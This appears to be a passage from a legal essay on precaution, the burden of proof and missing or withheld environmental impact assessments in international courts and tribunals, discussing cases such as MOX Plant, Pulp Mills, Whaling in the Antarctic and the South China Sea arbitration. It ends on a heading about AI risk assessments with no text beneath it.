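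The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Three of its early environmental cases were requests for provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights or the marine environment until a tribunal can hear the full case. At that stage neither side has to prove its whole case, so the judges can act on uncertain evidence without settling who bears the burden of proof.

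In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing programme, which caught tuna on top of Japan's last agreed quota. They said the stock was too depleted for this. Japan said it needed the catches to find out whether the stock was recovering. The tribunal said that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but that all three countries should act with "prudence and caution". It ordered them to keep to their last agreed quotas and to count any experimental catch against them.

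Japan thus had to stop its extra fishing although nobody had proved that it was harmful. In practice this looks a lot like a reversed burden, but the tribunal did not say that Japan had to prove the fishing harmless, and it had a convenient baseline in the quotas Japan had accepted. Judge Treves, in a separate opinion, considered a precautionary approach inherent in the idea of provisional measures. If he was right, we can infer little from the order about final judgments. An arbitral tribunal found in 2000 that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order, so there is no final judgment to compare it with.

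In *MOX Plant* (2001), Ireland argued that precaution required the United Kingdom to show that a plant it was about to open at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, would do no harm. The plant was to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. The United Kingdom answered that Ireland had produced no proof of serious harm and that precaution did not apply on the facts. The tribunal declined to stop the plant because it saw no urgent need to do so in the short time before an arbitral tribunal could take over. It said that prudence and caution required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them.

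Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, cites the *MOX Plant* case as support for reversing the burden of proof, because Judge Wolfrum wrote in a separate opinion that precaution has this effect. But Wolfrum also noted that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was part of customary law. Even if it was, he did not think Ireland could rely on it when requesting provisional measures, since any state with a plausible complaint would then obtain them automatically.

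The tuna and *MOX Plant* orders both refer to prudence and caution, yet Japan had to stop fishing and the United Kingdom could open its plant. This wording evidently does not determine which side loses when the evidence is uncertain.

In *Land Reclamation* (2003), Malaysia complained that Singapore was damaging the marine environment by extending its territory into the straits between them. The tribunal noted that Singapore had not assessed the effects on Malaysian waters and said it could not rule out harm. It ordered the two countries to appoint independent experts to study the effects within a year, and ordered Singapore in the meantime not to carry out the work in a way that might cause serious harm. The two governments settled the dispute in 2005, after the experts had reported.

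This may be the most useful of the three orders. The tribunal did not have to decide who should lose for lack of evidence, because it made the parties collect the evidence. But this remedy takes time, so it suits a reclamation project that can continue with adjustments better than a nuclear test that is over in a moment.

### Precaution becomes part of due diligence

In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed, the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber instead treated precaution as "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence". A sponsoring state must therefore act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, and it breaches that obligation if it disregards them.

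This leaves the burden of proof where it was but changes what the complaining state has to prove. The farmer's state could show that two studies had pointed to lasting damage to the soil, and that officials in the factory's state knew or should have known of them and did nothing. It would no longer need to show that the solvent killed the rice, so it could prove its case with documents even if scientists never agreed about the solvent. To get compensation, it would still need to prove that the solvent had caused its losses.

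Brunnée describes due diligence, as the chamber understood it, as a bridge between prevention and precaution. She points out that this lowers the threshold for procedural duties such as carrying out an EIA, since a plausible risk would be enough to trigger them. The International Court of Justice did not take up the idea when it decided the Costa Rica–Nicaragua cases four years later, although Dugard built on it in his separate opinion. Brunnée speculates that the judges could not agree on how the duties to assess and to prevent harm fit together, and so were unwilling to endorse a connection to precaution as well.

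In its climate opinion of May 2024, the law of the sea tribunal applied the same approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. It said that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it does not adequately account for the risks of activities under its control, even when there is insufficient evidence of how likely or severe the harm would be.

The International Court of Justice adopted the idea in its climate opinion of July 2025. In paragraphs 293 and 294 of the text published by the United Nations, the Court agreed with the 2011 opinion that a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk, and concluded that precaution, "where applicable, guides States in the determination of the required standard of conduct". The Court was describing a customary duty that binds every state, whereas the seabed chamber had been advising on mining.

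The wording leaves some doubt about how strict the duty is. The Court said that states "are required" to take appropriate measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm. Where the science is uncertain, it said only that they "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action. Yet it then endorsed the statement that ignoring a plausible risk is a breach. It did not explain how much evidence makes a risk plausible.

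Neither paragraph mentions the burden of proof, so they leave intact the Court's 2010 holding in *Pulp Mills* that precaution does not reverse it. The two rulings are consistent. In 2010 the Court accepted that precaution could influence what an obligation means but gave no example, and in 2025 it gave one.

Argentina might still have lost with this change. The 2005 warning from Uruguay's own environment agency was surely a plausible indication of risk, but Uruguay had not simply disregarded it, because it had required reductions elsewhere to offset the mill's nutrients.

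### A "full burden" for states outside the climate treaties

A later passage of the climate opinion comes closer to reversing the burden of proof. The Court said that a state which complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties probably complies, in substance, with its customary duties to prevent environmental harm and to co-operate. A state that is not party to one or more of those treaties may, in some cases, meet its customary duties by co-operating in an equivalent way. If it does not co-operate in that way, it bears "the full burden" of showing that its conduct complies with those duties.

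Normally the complaining state would have to prove that the other state does not comply. Foster therefore wonders whether the Court is signalling a potential reversal of this burden of proof. The question is reasonable, but the passage is weak support for a general rule. It is one sentence in an advisory opinion, which did not decide a case against any state, and the Court did not mention there its earlier rulings on proof.

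The sentence also has little to do with precaution. The state bears the burden because it has stayed outside the common system and does not match what the members do, not because the science is uncertain. One could read the sentence more modestly, as a reminder that such a state cannot cite the treaties as evidence of its good conduct and must find other evidence. On that reading the Court was describing a burden of production, but the phrase "full burden" suggests a heavier one.

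### Rules that make the acting state show safety

States have adopted texts that shift the burden of proof as a precaution, which judges have not done. An early example is the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. Article 11 requires those who propose an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If they do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, the activity should not proceed. The charter is not binding, and it covers so many activities that a state would find it hard to apply literally.

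The General Assembly was more specific about large driftnets. Fishing fleets hung these nets in the open ocean, sometimes over tens of kilometres, and the nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. In 1989 the Assembly recommended a moratorium on using them on the high seas from the end of June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or lift it later, if the countries concerned took effective conservation measures based on a joint, statistically sound analysis. In 1991 the Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium by the end of 1992, noting that the evidence had not shown the harm could be fully prevented.

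Here the countries that wanted to keep using the nets needed good data, and their opponents could cite the lack of it as a reason for a ban. The resolutions were only recommendations, and they covered a single fishing method, so fleets could still catch fish in other ways.

The 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, known as OSPAR, has a binding clause that moves the burden of proof. The convention banned the dumping of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste at sea but let France and the United Kingdom keep the option of resuming it after 15 years. To keep that option, they would have had to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger human health, harm marine life or interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea. Weeramantry quoted this clause against France in 1995 because France had agreed to prove safety in the Atlantic but resisted doing so in the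 Pacific.

That was a fair point about consistency, but it does not show that customary law contains the same rule. States often accept a treaty obligation because they do not already have it. The clause was also never tested, because France and the United Kingdom gave up the option in 1998.

The 1996 London Protocol on dumping at sea reverses the burden with a list. Its predecessor, the London Convention of 1972, prohibited dumping certain listed substances and allowed other waste with a permit, so a state could license the dumping of a new chemical unless someone had shown that it belonged on the prohibited list. The protocol prohibits dumping anything except the categories on a short "reverse list", which originally included dredged material, fish waste and old ships. A state that wants to dump anything else must persuade the other parties to amend the list, as they did in 2006 for carbon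 dioxide stored under the seabed.

Even waste on the list needs a permit, and the applicant must assess the likely effects of dumping it. If the assessment has too little information to determine those effects, the authorities should stop considering dumping as an option. Missing information therefore rules out a permit, so no judge has to decide who bears the burden of proof.

The reverse list works partly because dumping is easy to define and usually has an alternative on land. The parties also make most of the difficult judgements when they negotiate the list. They would probably argue for decades over a similar list for all industrial chemicals.

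Kandala also cites the 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica, which would have reversed the burden of proof by forbidding mining until an assessment showed that it would not significantly harm the environment. But the convention never entered into force. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states replaced it with a protocol that bans mining even if there is evidence that it would be safe.

### In trade law, the cautious state must do the study

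The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, starts from the opposite position. A state that restricts imports for health reasons must base the restriction on a risk assessment. So if the rice farmer's country banned rice grown with a new pesticide, it could not simply wait for the exporting country to prove the pesticide safe.

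In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The Community argued that precaution justified the ban. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, thought it unnecessary and probably imprudent to decide whether precaution had become customary law. It held that, either way, precaution could not override the explicit duty to base the ban on a risk assessment.

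The Community's scientific studies mostly examined whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, and did not examine the residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to promote growth. The Community had no assessment at all for one of the six hormones. The Appellate Body found that the ban breached the agreement.

This does not quite reverse the burden of proof against the cautious state. The panel that first heard the case had placed the burden on the Community, but the Appellate Body held that the complaining countries first had to make a prima facie case, which the Community then had to answer. The Appellate Body also said that a risk assessment need not produce a number and that a government may rely on respectable minority opinion among scientists. The agreement separately allows provisional restrictions when the evidence is insufficient, as long as the government seeks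 more information and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. The Community had not relied on that clause.

Under the London Protocol, a state that wants to dump waste at sea must justify itself, because the parties treat a sea free of waste as normal. World Trade Organization members treat open trade as normal, so the trade rules place the burden on a state that wants to close its market. A judge cannot choose between these starting points on the basis of precaution alone.

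### Should the burden move?

Kandala lists three common grounds for giving one party the burden of proof: that it wants to change the status quo, has the best access to the relevant information, or has more resources and power. The first is little help in a dispute between neighbours, because the farmer's state will say the status quo is healthy fields and the factory's state will say it is the freedom to license factories.

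Access to information is a better argument, since the state that controls the factory can usually study it at far lower cost than its neighbour. Kandala adds that those who create a danger also profit from it, so society can reasonably expect them to pay for studying it. In *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof in International Environmental Law*, Ambrus (2012) also treats the question as one of fairness.

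The reply is that the acting state does not always hold the evidence. Costa Rica built the road, but Nicaragua controlled the river that the road was allegedly damaging. When the acting state does hold the evidence, a court can require disclosure without making that state lose every case that remains uncertain. This reply seems right for existing evidence, but it is weaker for studies that nobody has carried out, because a state cannot disclose the results of a study it never did.

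A second argument for reversing the burden of proof compares the two possible mistakes. If judges wrongly stop a safe factory, its owner loses money but can open it later, whereas if they wrongly allow a dangerous one, the soil may never recover. It therefore makes sense to decide uncertain cases against the side whose activity could do permanent harm.

However, stopping an activity can also do lasting damage. The new solvent might replace an older one that is known to poison farm workers, in which case people would die each year it was delayed. A rule that requires proof of safety only for the new product would protect the old one, however dangerous it is. The comparison therefore supports reversing the burden only where the harm from acting is clearly worse and harder to undo than the harm from waiting.

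The best-known objection to reversing the burden is that nobody can prove something is harmless. A thousand clean tests do not rule out harm in the next one. If the factory's state must exclude every possible danger, it will always lose, so the reversed burden amounts to a ban. The Appellate Body made a related point in *EC – Hormones*, saying that the uncertainty that theoretically always remains is not the kind of risk a government has to assess.

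The objection is strong against a demand for absolute proof, such as New Zealand's demand that France show there was no risk at all, but much weaker against a reasonable standard of proof. Governments agreed at the 1992 Rio conference that states should not allow the storage of radioactive waste near the sea unless they determine that the scientific evidence shows "no unacceptable risk", a test that a state can meet with good studies.

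The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, whom Kandala cites, objects that reversing the burden of proof replaces "innocent until proven guilty" with "guilty until proven innocent". The comparison with criminal law is only partly apt. Courts protect defendants strongly because a wrongful conviction is a grave injustice, but a factory owner who has to wait for a permit has not been convicted of anything. Many countries already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people regard this as presuming guilt. Wiener's objection is stronger in a lawsuit after the event, when a court may declare that a state has broken the law and order it to pay. Doing so because the state could not disprove an accusation is much harsher than refusing it a permit.

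Critics also worry that reversing the burden would block useful activity, since almost any large project might harm a neighbour. The treaty examples suggest limiting the reversal to a few activities that are unusually dangerous or easy to replace. A general rule for every factory, road and dam would be much harder to defend. Weeramantry's milder version would also help, because the complaining state would need some real evidence before the burden moved.

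Scientific opinion can change after a ruling, whichever side carries the burden. In her 2011 book *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals*, Foster discusses possible justifications and techniques for a precautionary reversal of the burden of proof, and proposes a procedure for reassessing exceptional cases after important new discoveries. Under such a procedure, a state that had failed to prove its project safe, or to prove that another state's project was harmful, could try again with better data. Paragraph 63 of the 1974 judgment might have worked like this for New Zealand if the majority had read it more broadly.

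Another reason to shift the burden by treaty rather than in court is that a treaty gives states advance notice. A state that joins the London Protocol knows before it licenses any dumping that it will need an assessment, and can tell its officials to prepare one. If the Court had reversed the burden in *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay would have learned only from the judgment that it should have been collecting proof of safety since 2003.

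## What follows when an assessment is missing or withheld?

A state that skips a required assessment breaks a rule, and a court can hold it responsible for that breach alone. The court may also treat the missing assessment as evidence on another question, such as whether the project was dangerous. In *Pulp Mills* and the road case, the International Court of Justice found a procedural breach but gave the neighbouring state only a declaration. The Court has given missing documents more weight in disputes about naval mines, an expulsion and whaling, but it has never inferred environmental harm from the absence of a study.

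### What Argentina and Nicaragua got

Because of Uruguay's breaches, Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to order Uruguay to end its wrongful acts, dismantle the Orion mill, pay for losses to tourism and agriculture, and guarantee that it would follow the consultation procedure in future. The Court refused all of these requests. It held that its finding against Uruguay was "satisfaction", a form of redress that acknowledges a wrong without repairing material damage.

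The Court rejected most of Argentina's requests. Uruguay's procedural breaches had already ended, so the Court had no reason to order Uruguay to stop them. It rejected the compensation claim because Argentina had not proved a substantive breach. The Court also presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing a case, so it orders guarantees against repetition only in special circumstances.

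Argentina's request to have the mill dismantled was harder to decide. Customary law provides for restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. Argentina argued that Uruguay could not complain about the cost, because it had told the Court in 2006 that it accepted the risk of having to dismantle the mills. Uruguay replied that demolition would be strikingly disproportionate to a breach of procedure. Without weighing the cost, the Court held that demolition was the wrong remedy because Uruguay had been free to build once negotiations failed and had not breached any substantive obligation.

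In 2015, the International Court of Justice also refused Nicaragua's requests for restoration of the riverside, compensation, and an order that Costa Rica carry out an EIA before any further development in the border area. The Court said that restitution and compensation repair material injury, and Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm. It refused to order an EIA because Costa Rica accepted that it would need one for further works that carried a risk of significant harm, and the Court saw no reason to doubt that it would comply.

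In the same judgment, the Court held that Nicaragua had to compensate Costa Rica for material damage on the land Nicaragua had unlawfully occupied. The two countries could not agree on a sum, so the Court set it at about $379,000 in 2018. Costa Rica, however, paid nothing for failing to carry out an EIA.

This is a weak deterrent. Suppose an EIA for the solvent factory would take a year, and officials suspect its findings will be unwelcome. If they skip it and nobody can prove that the factory harmed the neighbour's rice, the worst they can expect from the Court is a statement that they broke the law.

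A declaration may still help. Brunnée notes that a breach of procedure is easier to establish than harm, and that holding a state to its procedural duties can sometimes prompt it to correct harmful conduct. This is most plausible while a project is still under way. Costa Rica had begun repairing its road, and the Court said it expected the work to continue. But the Orion mill had been running for more than two years when the Court ruled, so a better procedure could no longer affect its location.

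### Building at one's own risk

Under the 1975 river treaty, Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills while the procedure for informing and negotiating with Argentina was still running. Uruguay said it had done only preparatory work during the talks, such as laying the Orion mill's foundations. The Court held that this work was part of building the mill and so breached the treaty.

The talks failed on 3 February 2006. Argentina argued that Uruguay then had to wait for the Court's ruling, because otherwise the mill would be finished before the judges decided. Uruguay answered that such a rule would let either country block the other's development by objecting to it.

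The International Court of Justice sided with Uruguay in paragraphs 154 to 157 of the judgment. It found that the treaty did not ban construction after the negotiation period and did not give the Court the task of deciding whether a project should go ahead. The state may therefore build "at its own risk" once negotiations end.

Uruguay was taking a real risk only if the mill turned out to be harmful and Argentina could prove it. The Court had said in 2006 that construction would not create a fait accompli, so if it had later found that the mill was polluting the river, it might have ordered changes or even demolition, despite the money already spent. But without proof of pollution, only the procedural breach remained, and the Court did not think that breach justified dismantling the mill.

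The ruling is also lenient towards a state that has ignored the earlier steps. The Court found that Uruguay had disregarded the whole co-operation mechanism, yet the ban on building ended when the talks failed, as it would have for a state that had followed every step. The Court could have required Uruguay to go back and submit its plans properly. But Argentina had by then received the files and discussed the mills with Uruguay, so repeating the procedure might have achieved little except delay.

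### Is procedure a guide to substance?

Argentina argued that a breach of the procedural obligations automatically breached the substantive ones too, while Uruguay wanted the Court to examine each kind separately. The Court accepted a "functional link" between them, since consulting a neighbour helps to prevent harm, but held that a state must answer for each kind separately. A state can follow the procedure and still pollute the river. It can also ignore the procedure without causing any pollution, for instance because the project is later abandoned, as the ENCE mill was.

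Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected that, under the majority's approach, a procedural breach "would not matter very much" unless someone also proved a substantive one. They observed that the substantive rules on shared resources are very general and often conflict. A river treaty may call for "equitable and rational utilization", for example, without making clear how much effluent that allows. They therefore considered compliance with procedure "an essential indicator" of whether a state has met its substantive obligations. They also wrote that the two countries might have chosen a more suitable site if Uruguay had followed the required steps.

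Their claim is more modest than Argentina's, because an indicator is evidence and can be outweighed. It is persuasive about due diligence, because a government that keeps its plans from its neighbour misses comments from the people most likely to notice a danger to themselves, and that is a reason to doubt that it took proper care. The claim is much less persuasive about pollution, because the mill's effluent would have had the same effect on the river whether or not CARU had received the file.

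The majority did not separate these points or discuss whether the procedural breaches were evidence of a lack of diligence. But the dissent did not say how much weight this evidence should have, or what Uruguay would have had to show to overcome it.

### How the Court inferred that Albania knew

*Corfu Channel* shows how much judges may infer when one state controls the place where the evidence is. The United Kingdom first alleged that Albania had laid the mines itself, but hardly tried to prove it. It then alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, said he had seen sailors load mines onto the ships. The International Court of Justice (1949) found that this evidence lacked the certainty needed for such a serious charge.

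The remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act in its waters, and cannot just reply that it knows nothing about it. Up to a point, it may also have to say what it did to find out. This resembles a burden of production, but the burden of proof stayed with the United Kingdom. The Court let the United Kingdom rely more freely on inferences, provided they left "no room for reasonable doubt".

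The United Kingdom met it with two sets of facts. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the minefield was discovered that November, Albania complained to the United Nations about British ships but did not protest about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty.

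The other set of facts concerned what Albanian lookouts could see. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the coast. They tested visibility from a lookout post on a moonless night, using a small blacked-out motor ship. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and first saw it at 570 metres. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

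Albania held no inquiry into the explosions, although they had happened in its own waters, while Greece immediately appointed a commission to look into them. The Court took Albania's inaction as a further indication that it knew about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

The reasoning about an inquiry after an explosion could also apply to an assessment before a project, although the two are different. Suppose the neighbour's rice dies and the factory's government refuses to test the effluent. The neighbour could cite the refusal as a sign that officials already suspected the factory. The refusal alone would not be enough, because Albania's failure to investigate was only one of many connected pieces of evidence. If a fungus could equally well have killed the rice, the evidence would not lead to a single conclusion.

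### Article 49 and the British naval orders

Article 49 of the Court's Statute allows the judges to ask a party for any document or explanation, even before the hearings begin. If the party refuses, the Court must take "formal note", but the article specifies no further consequence. The Court cannot search a government's archives or fine it for keeping them closed, so the most obvious penalty available is an adverse inference, which Article 49 does not rule out.

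The judges used this power against the United Kingdom in *Corfu Channel*. Albania claimed that British warships had violated its sovereignty by sailing through the strait on a political mission. A British commander had written that his crew made the most of the chance to study Albanian defences, and referred to a set of orders called XCU. When the Court asked for the orders, the United Kingdom refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them.

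The International Court of Justice held that it could not draw conclusions from this refusal that differed from those suggested by "the actual events". The ships had passed with their guns in the normal position and had not opened fire, even after two of them struck mines. The British representative said that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone shot at the ships. The judges found, by 14 votes to 2, that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

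The other evidence best explains why the Court held Albania's silence against it but did not hold British secrecy against Britain, a difference that may seem unfair. Albania's silence fitted everything else the judges knew, whereas the worst reading of the British orders did not fit how the ships had behaved. Even so, a lawyer's description of a document that nobody else may read is poor evidence. In the road case, the Court gave no weight to a similar assurance from Costa Rica's counsel about a preliminary assessment.

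The Court was just as cautious in the genocide case that Bosnia brought against Serbia. Serbia had supplied documents from its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia wanted the Court to demand complete copies, but the judges declined. In their 2007 judgment, they explained that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the records of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They also noted Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions, but did not say that they had drawn any. Al-Khasawneh, who dissented in that case too, thought the Court should have demanded the complete documents.

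There are good reasons for this reluctance. A government may keep a document secret because it reveals the range of its radar, not because it would lose the case. The judges also cannot know what an unseen document contains, and they may be unwilling to find a state responsible for something as grave as genocide on a guess. But if refusing to produce a document never has consequences, a state with damaging papers will always do better by hiding them.

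These reasons are weaker for EIAs. States draw up EIAs partly so that others can examine them, and accusing a government of polluting a river is much less serious than accusing it of genocide. A government could still have a genuine security reason for withholding part of an EIA, for instance if the project were a naval base. The Court could then ask for a version without the sensitive pages before drawing any conclusion.

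### A man expelled and the papers nobody could find

In November 2010, seven months after *Pulp Mills*, the Court qualified the burden-of-proof rule it had applied there. Guinea had brought the new case on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Diallo had sued to recover debts he believed the state and companies in which it held large stakes owed his own companies. The government ordered his expulsion, arrested him on 5 November 1995 and put him on a plane at the end of January 1996.

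The International Court of Justice's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) cites *Pulp Mills* for the usual rule that the party alleging a fact must prove it, but adds that the rule is not absolute. Someone who complains that officials denied him procedural guarantees usually cannot prove that something did not happen. Officials who followed the procedure can generally produce the paperwork to show it. The Court concluded that, for facts of this kind, "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof".

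It set limits on this inference. A court cannot always infer a breach from missing evidence, because some obligations do not normally produce written documents. The court must also consider how much time has passed, since old files get lost.

The Congo lost on several points because papers were missing. It claimed that it had released Diallo after two days and arrested him again in January. But the file contained only a committal note from 5 November and a release document from 10 January, with nothing to show a release or arrest in between. The judges therefore found that he had been detained continuously for 66 days. The Congo also had no evidence that officials had reviewed his detention every 48 hours, as its own law required, or that they had told him why they were arresting him.

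Guinea still had to support its other allegations. It said that the police had arrested Diallo again on 14 January and that guards had threatened to kill him. It had earlier given the date of the arrest as 17 January. Guinea had no evidence for either claim, and the Court rejected both. The Court accepted only that he was in detention from 25 January, because the Congo admitted this.

The International Court of Justice also used the gaps to help establish a more serious wrong. It found the detention arbitrary partly because officials appeared not to have checked whether it was necessary, and partly because the Congo had never given a convincing reason for the expulsion. A detention is arbitrary if there is no good reason for it, so the lack of any recorded reason is direct evidence of arbitrariness, whereas a missing EIA is not direct evidence of pollution.

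The reasoning fits a claim that a government never carried out an EIA, because an EIA for a factory is a written study. It fits a preliminary assessment less well, because an official might look at a map and conclude in five minutes that a small project is harmless, without writing anything down. Costa Rica's road was not a small project, so it was reasonable to expect some record of a preliminary assessment.

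### Whales and the research Japan had not done

Japan lost *Whaling in the Antarctic* partly because an analysis was missing. The International Whaling Commission has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, but the whaling convention allows states to issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan issued such permits for JARPA II, a government programme in the Southern Ocean. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was not really for research.

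The International Court of Justice (2014) examined whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, were reasonable in relation to its stated research objectives. In the summary at the head of its judgment, the Court accepted that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself, because non-lethal methods could not supply at least some of the data. But it held that the research plan should have included some analysis of whether non-lethal methods were feasible.

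According to the Court's press release, the International Court of Justice found no evidence that Japan had done any such studies, either when it decided how many whales to kill or in later years, when it kept the same targets. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2014) reports that the Court also saw no evidence that Japan had considered killing fewer whales and relying more on non-lethal sampling.

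The Court counted the missing studies against Japan because a government genuinely planning research would have wanted to know whether it could get its data while killing fewer whales. It did not ask what the studies would have found. The Court also found weaknesses in how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, the number of whales it had actually caught, the programme's duration and its scientific output, so it is impossible to say whether the lack of studies would have been enough on its own for the Court to rule against Japan.

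As the Fisheries Agency of Japan quotes it, the Court concluded that "the evidence does not establish" that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable. The lack of conclusive evidence therefore counted against Japan, whereas in *Pulp Mills* it had helped the state whose conduct was in question. One explanation is that Japan was relying on an exception to a ban, and the party that relies on an exception usually has to show that it applies. The Court did not present this as a reversal of the burden of proof, and a single sentence is too little evidence to infer one.

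The Court also ordered a much stronger remedy than in the river cases, requiring Japan to revoke its existing permits for JARPA II and grant no more. It could do this because the missing analysis had helped to prove that the permits were unlawful, whereas the mill and the road had remained lawful in substance despite the missing EIA.

Japan then drew up a new programme, NEWREP-A, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan explained how it responded to the judgment, including on whether non-lethal methods were feasible. Whaling resumed in late 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year, compared with about 850 under the old plan. A state can therefore supply a missing analysis and resume the activity. But the judgment also had a practical effect, since the planned catch fell by more than half.

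### When Uganda had to disprove causation

The Court has once required a state to disprove that it caused particular injuries. In 2005 it held that Uganda had unlawfully used force in the Congo and had occupied the north-eastern district of Ituri. As the occupying power, Uganda had a duty of vigilance to prevent abuses by others as well as by its own soldiers, and it had failed to do so. The two countries could not agree on reparations, so the Court decided the amount in 2022.

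According to the summary at the head of the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* judgment (2022), Uganda had to prove that a particular injury in Ituri was not caused by its failure to meet its obligations as an occupying power. This works like a rebuttable presumption, which treats one fact as established once another is shown, unless the other party disproves it. According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, the Congo still had to show at least prima facie that the injury had occurred. For example, if the Congo showed that a militia had burned a village in Ituri, Uganda would have to prove that proper vigilance would not have prevented the attack.

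Outside Ituri, the Congo kept the burden of proof. Uganda did not have to pay for damage there by rebel groups it did not control, but it did have to pay for damage resulting from its unlawful support of armed groups. The final award was $325 million. Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million* explains that the amount took account of the uncertainty of using a lower standard of proof. The Congo did not have to document every loss fully, but it received less than it might have with better evidence.

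This judgment could be used to argue that a missing EIA should have stronger effects. Argentina and Nicaragua both lost on causation, although each had already shown that the other state had breached a duty meant to prevent harm. On that argument, if the farmer's state showed that its neighbour had skipped an EIA for the solvent factory and that the rice had died, the neighbour would have to prove that something other than the factory killed it.

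The analogy is imperfect. An occupying power controls the place where the injuries happen, and can police it and investigate crimes there. The factory's state controls the factory but not the rice fields, where a fungus or bad irrigation might have caused the damage. Uganda's burden also followed from its control of Ituri and its duty of vigilance there, not from the loss of a document. The judgment still shows that the Court is willing to shift the burden of proving causation for a specific reason, without changing the general rule.

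### The assessment China said it had made

An arbitral tribunal, not the International Court of Justice, has dealt most directly with a withheld assessment. The Philippines brought the case against China under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly over the artificial islands China had built on seven reefs in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, and the tribunal issued its award in July 2016.

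Article 206 of the convention applies when a state has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity it is planning may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. The state must then assess the potential effects as far as practicable, and must communicate reports of the results. The tribunal thought the building work was so large that China could not reasonably have believed it would be harmless.

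Chinese officials had repeatedly said that their government had carried out thorough environmental studies. Neither the Philippines nor the tribunal's own experts could find a report that amounted to an EIA. The tribunal asked China for a copy and did not receive one. It noted that China had made its views known in other ways during the case and could have drawn attention to an EIA if it had wanted to.

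The arbitrators said they could not make a definite finding on whether China had prepared an EIA. They did not need to, because Article 206 requires a state to communicate its assessment as well as make it. As far as they knew, China had not communicated one to any international body, so they found that it had breached the article.

A state that carries out an excellent environmental impact assessment but withholds it is in breach, just like a state that never carried one out. The Philippines therefore did not have to prove what was in China's files, and the tribunal did not have to guess.

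The tribunal also found that the building work had severely damaged the reefs. It based this finding on evidence about the reefs themselves, including a report from independent coral experts, and did not treat China's silence as proof of the damage.

Under the three steps from the 2015 cases, a government whose EIA finds no risk of significant harm can keep the study to itself unless a treaty requires it to be shared. A neighbour that sues may then have to ask the Court to request the study under Article 49 of its Statute.

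### How much is a missing study worth as evidence?

The answer depends partly on whether the EIA exists. If a government has one but refuses to show it, a natural inference is that the findings are bad, because a government with a reassuring study would normally want the judges to read it. If it never carried out an EIA, nobody knows what the study would have shown, and the most one can infer is that officials did not want to know or did not care.

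It depends even more on what the other side is trying to prove. Suppose the factory's government cannot produce an EIA. The farmer's state could use this as follows:

| What the farmer's state wants to prove | How much the missing EIA helps |
|---|---|
| The government carried out no EIA | A great deal. Under the reasoning in *Diallo*, a government should be able to produce a document of this kind. |
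| The government did not take proper care | Quite a lot, if the factory was obviously risky. *Whaling* shows that judges may count a missing analysis against the way a state made its decision. |
| The factory posed a significant risk | Little. In the road case, the Court worked out the risk from the road's size and location. |
| The factory killed the rice | Very little. Argentina and Nicaragua both had to prove harm separately, and failed. |

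The missing EIA helps less towards the bottom of the table because it is an omission by officials. That makes it good evidence about officials but poor evidence about solvents and rice, since a careless government may avoid harm by luck and a careful one may still cause it.

The argument for giving a missing assessment more weight is fairness. Like Nicaragua in the road case, the affected state may have no record of conditions before the project began, and so be unable to show what changed. The government that failed to make the record then benefits from that failure.

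The Court could resolve doubts about the missing measurements in favour of the farmer's state without reversing the burden of proof for the whole case. For instance, it could assume that the soil was clean before the factory opened. The farmer's state would still have to show that the solvent is in the soil now and that it can kill rice. *Corfu Channel* supports this approach, but the Court has not yet used that judgment this way in an environmental case.

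The Court has also never said that it must draw an adverse inference from a missing EIA, so a state cannot count on it doing so. The farmer's state would be wise to ask the judges early to request the EIA under Article 49. If the government then refuses or admits that it has none, that response is on the record, and the farmer's state can use it alongside its other evidence.

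## Which written risk assessments do AI rules already require, and what happens when one is missing?

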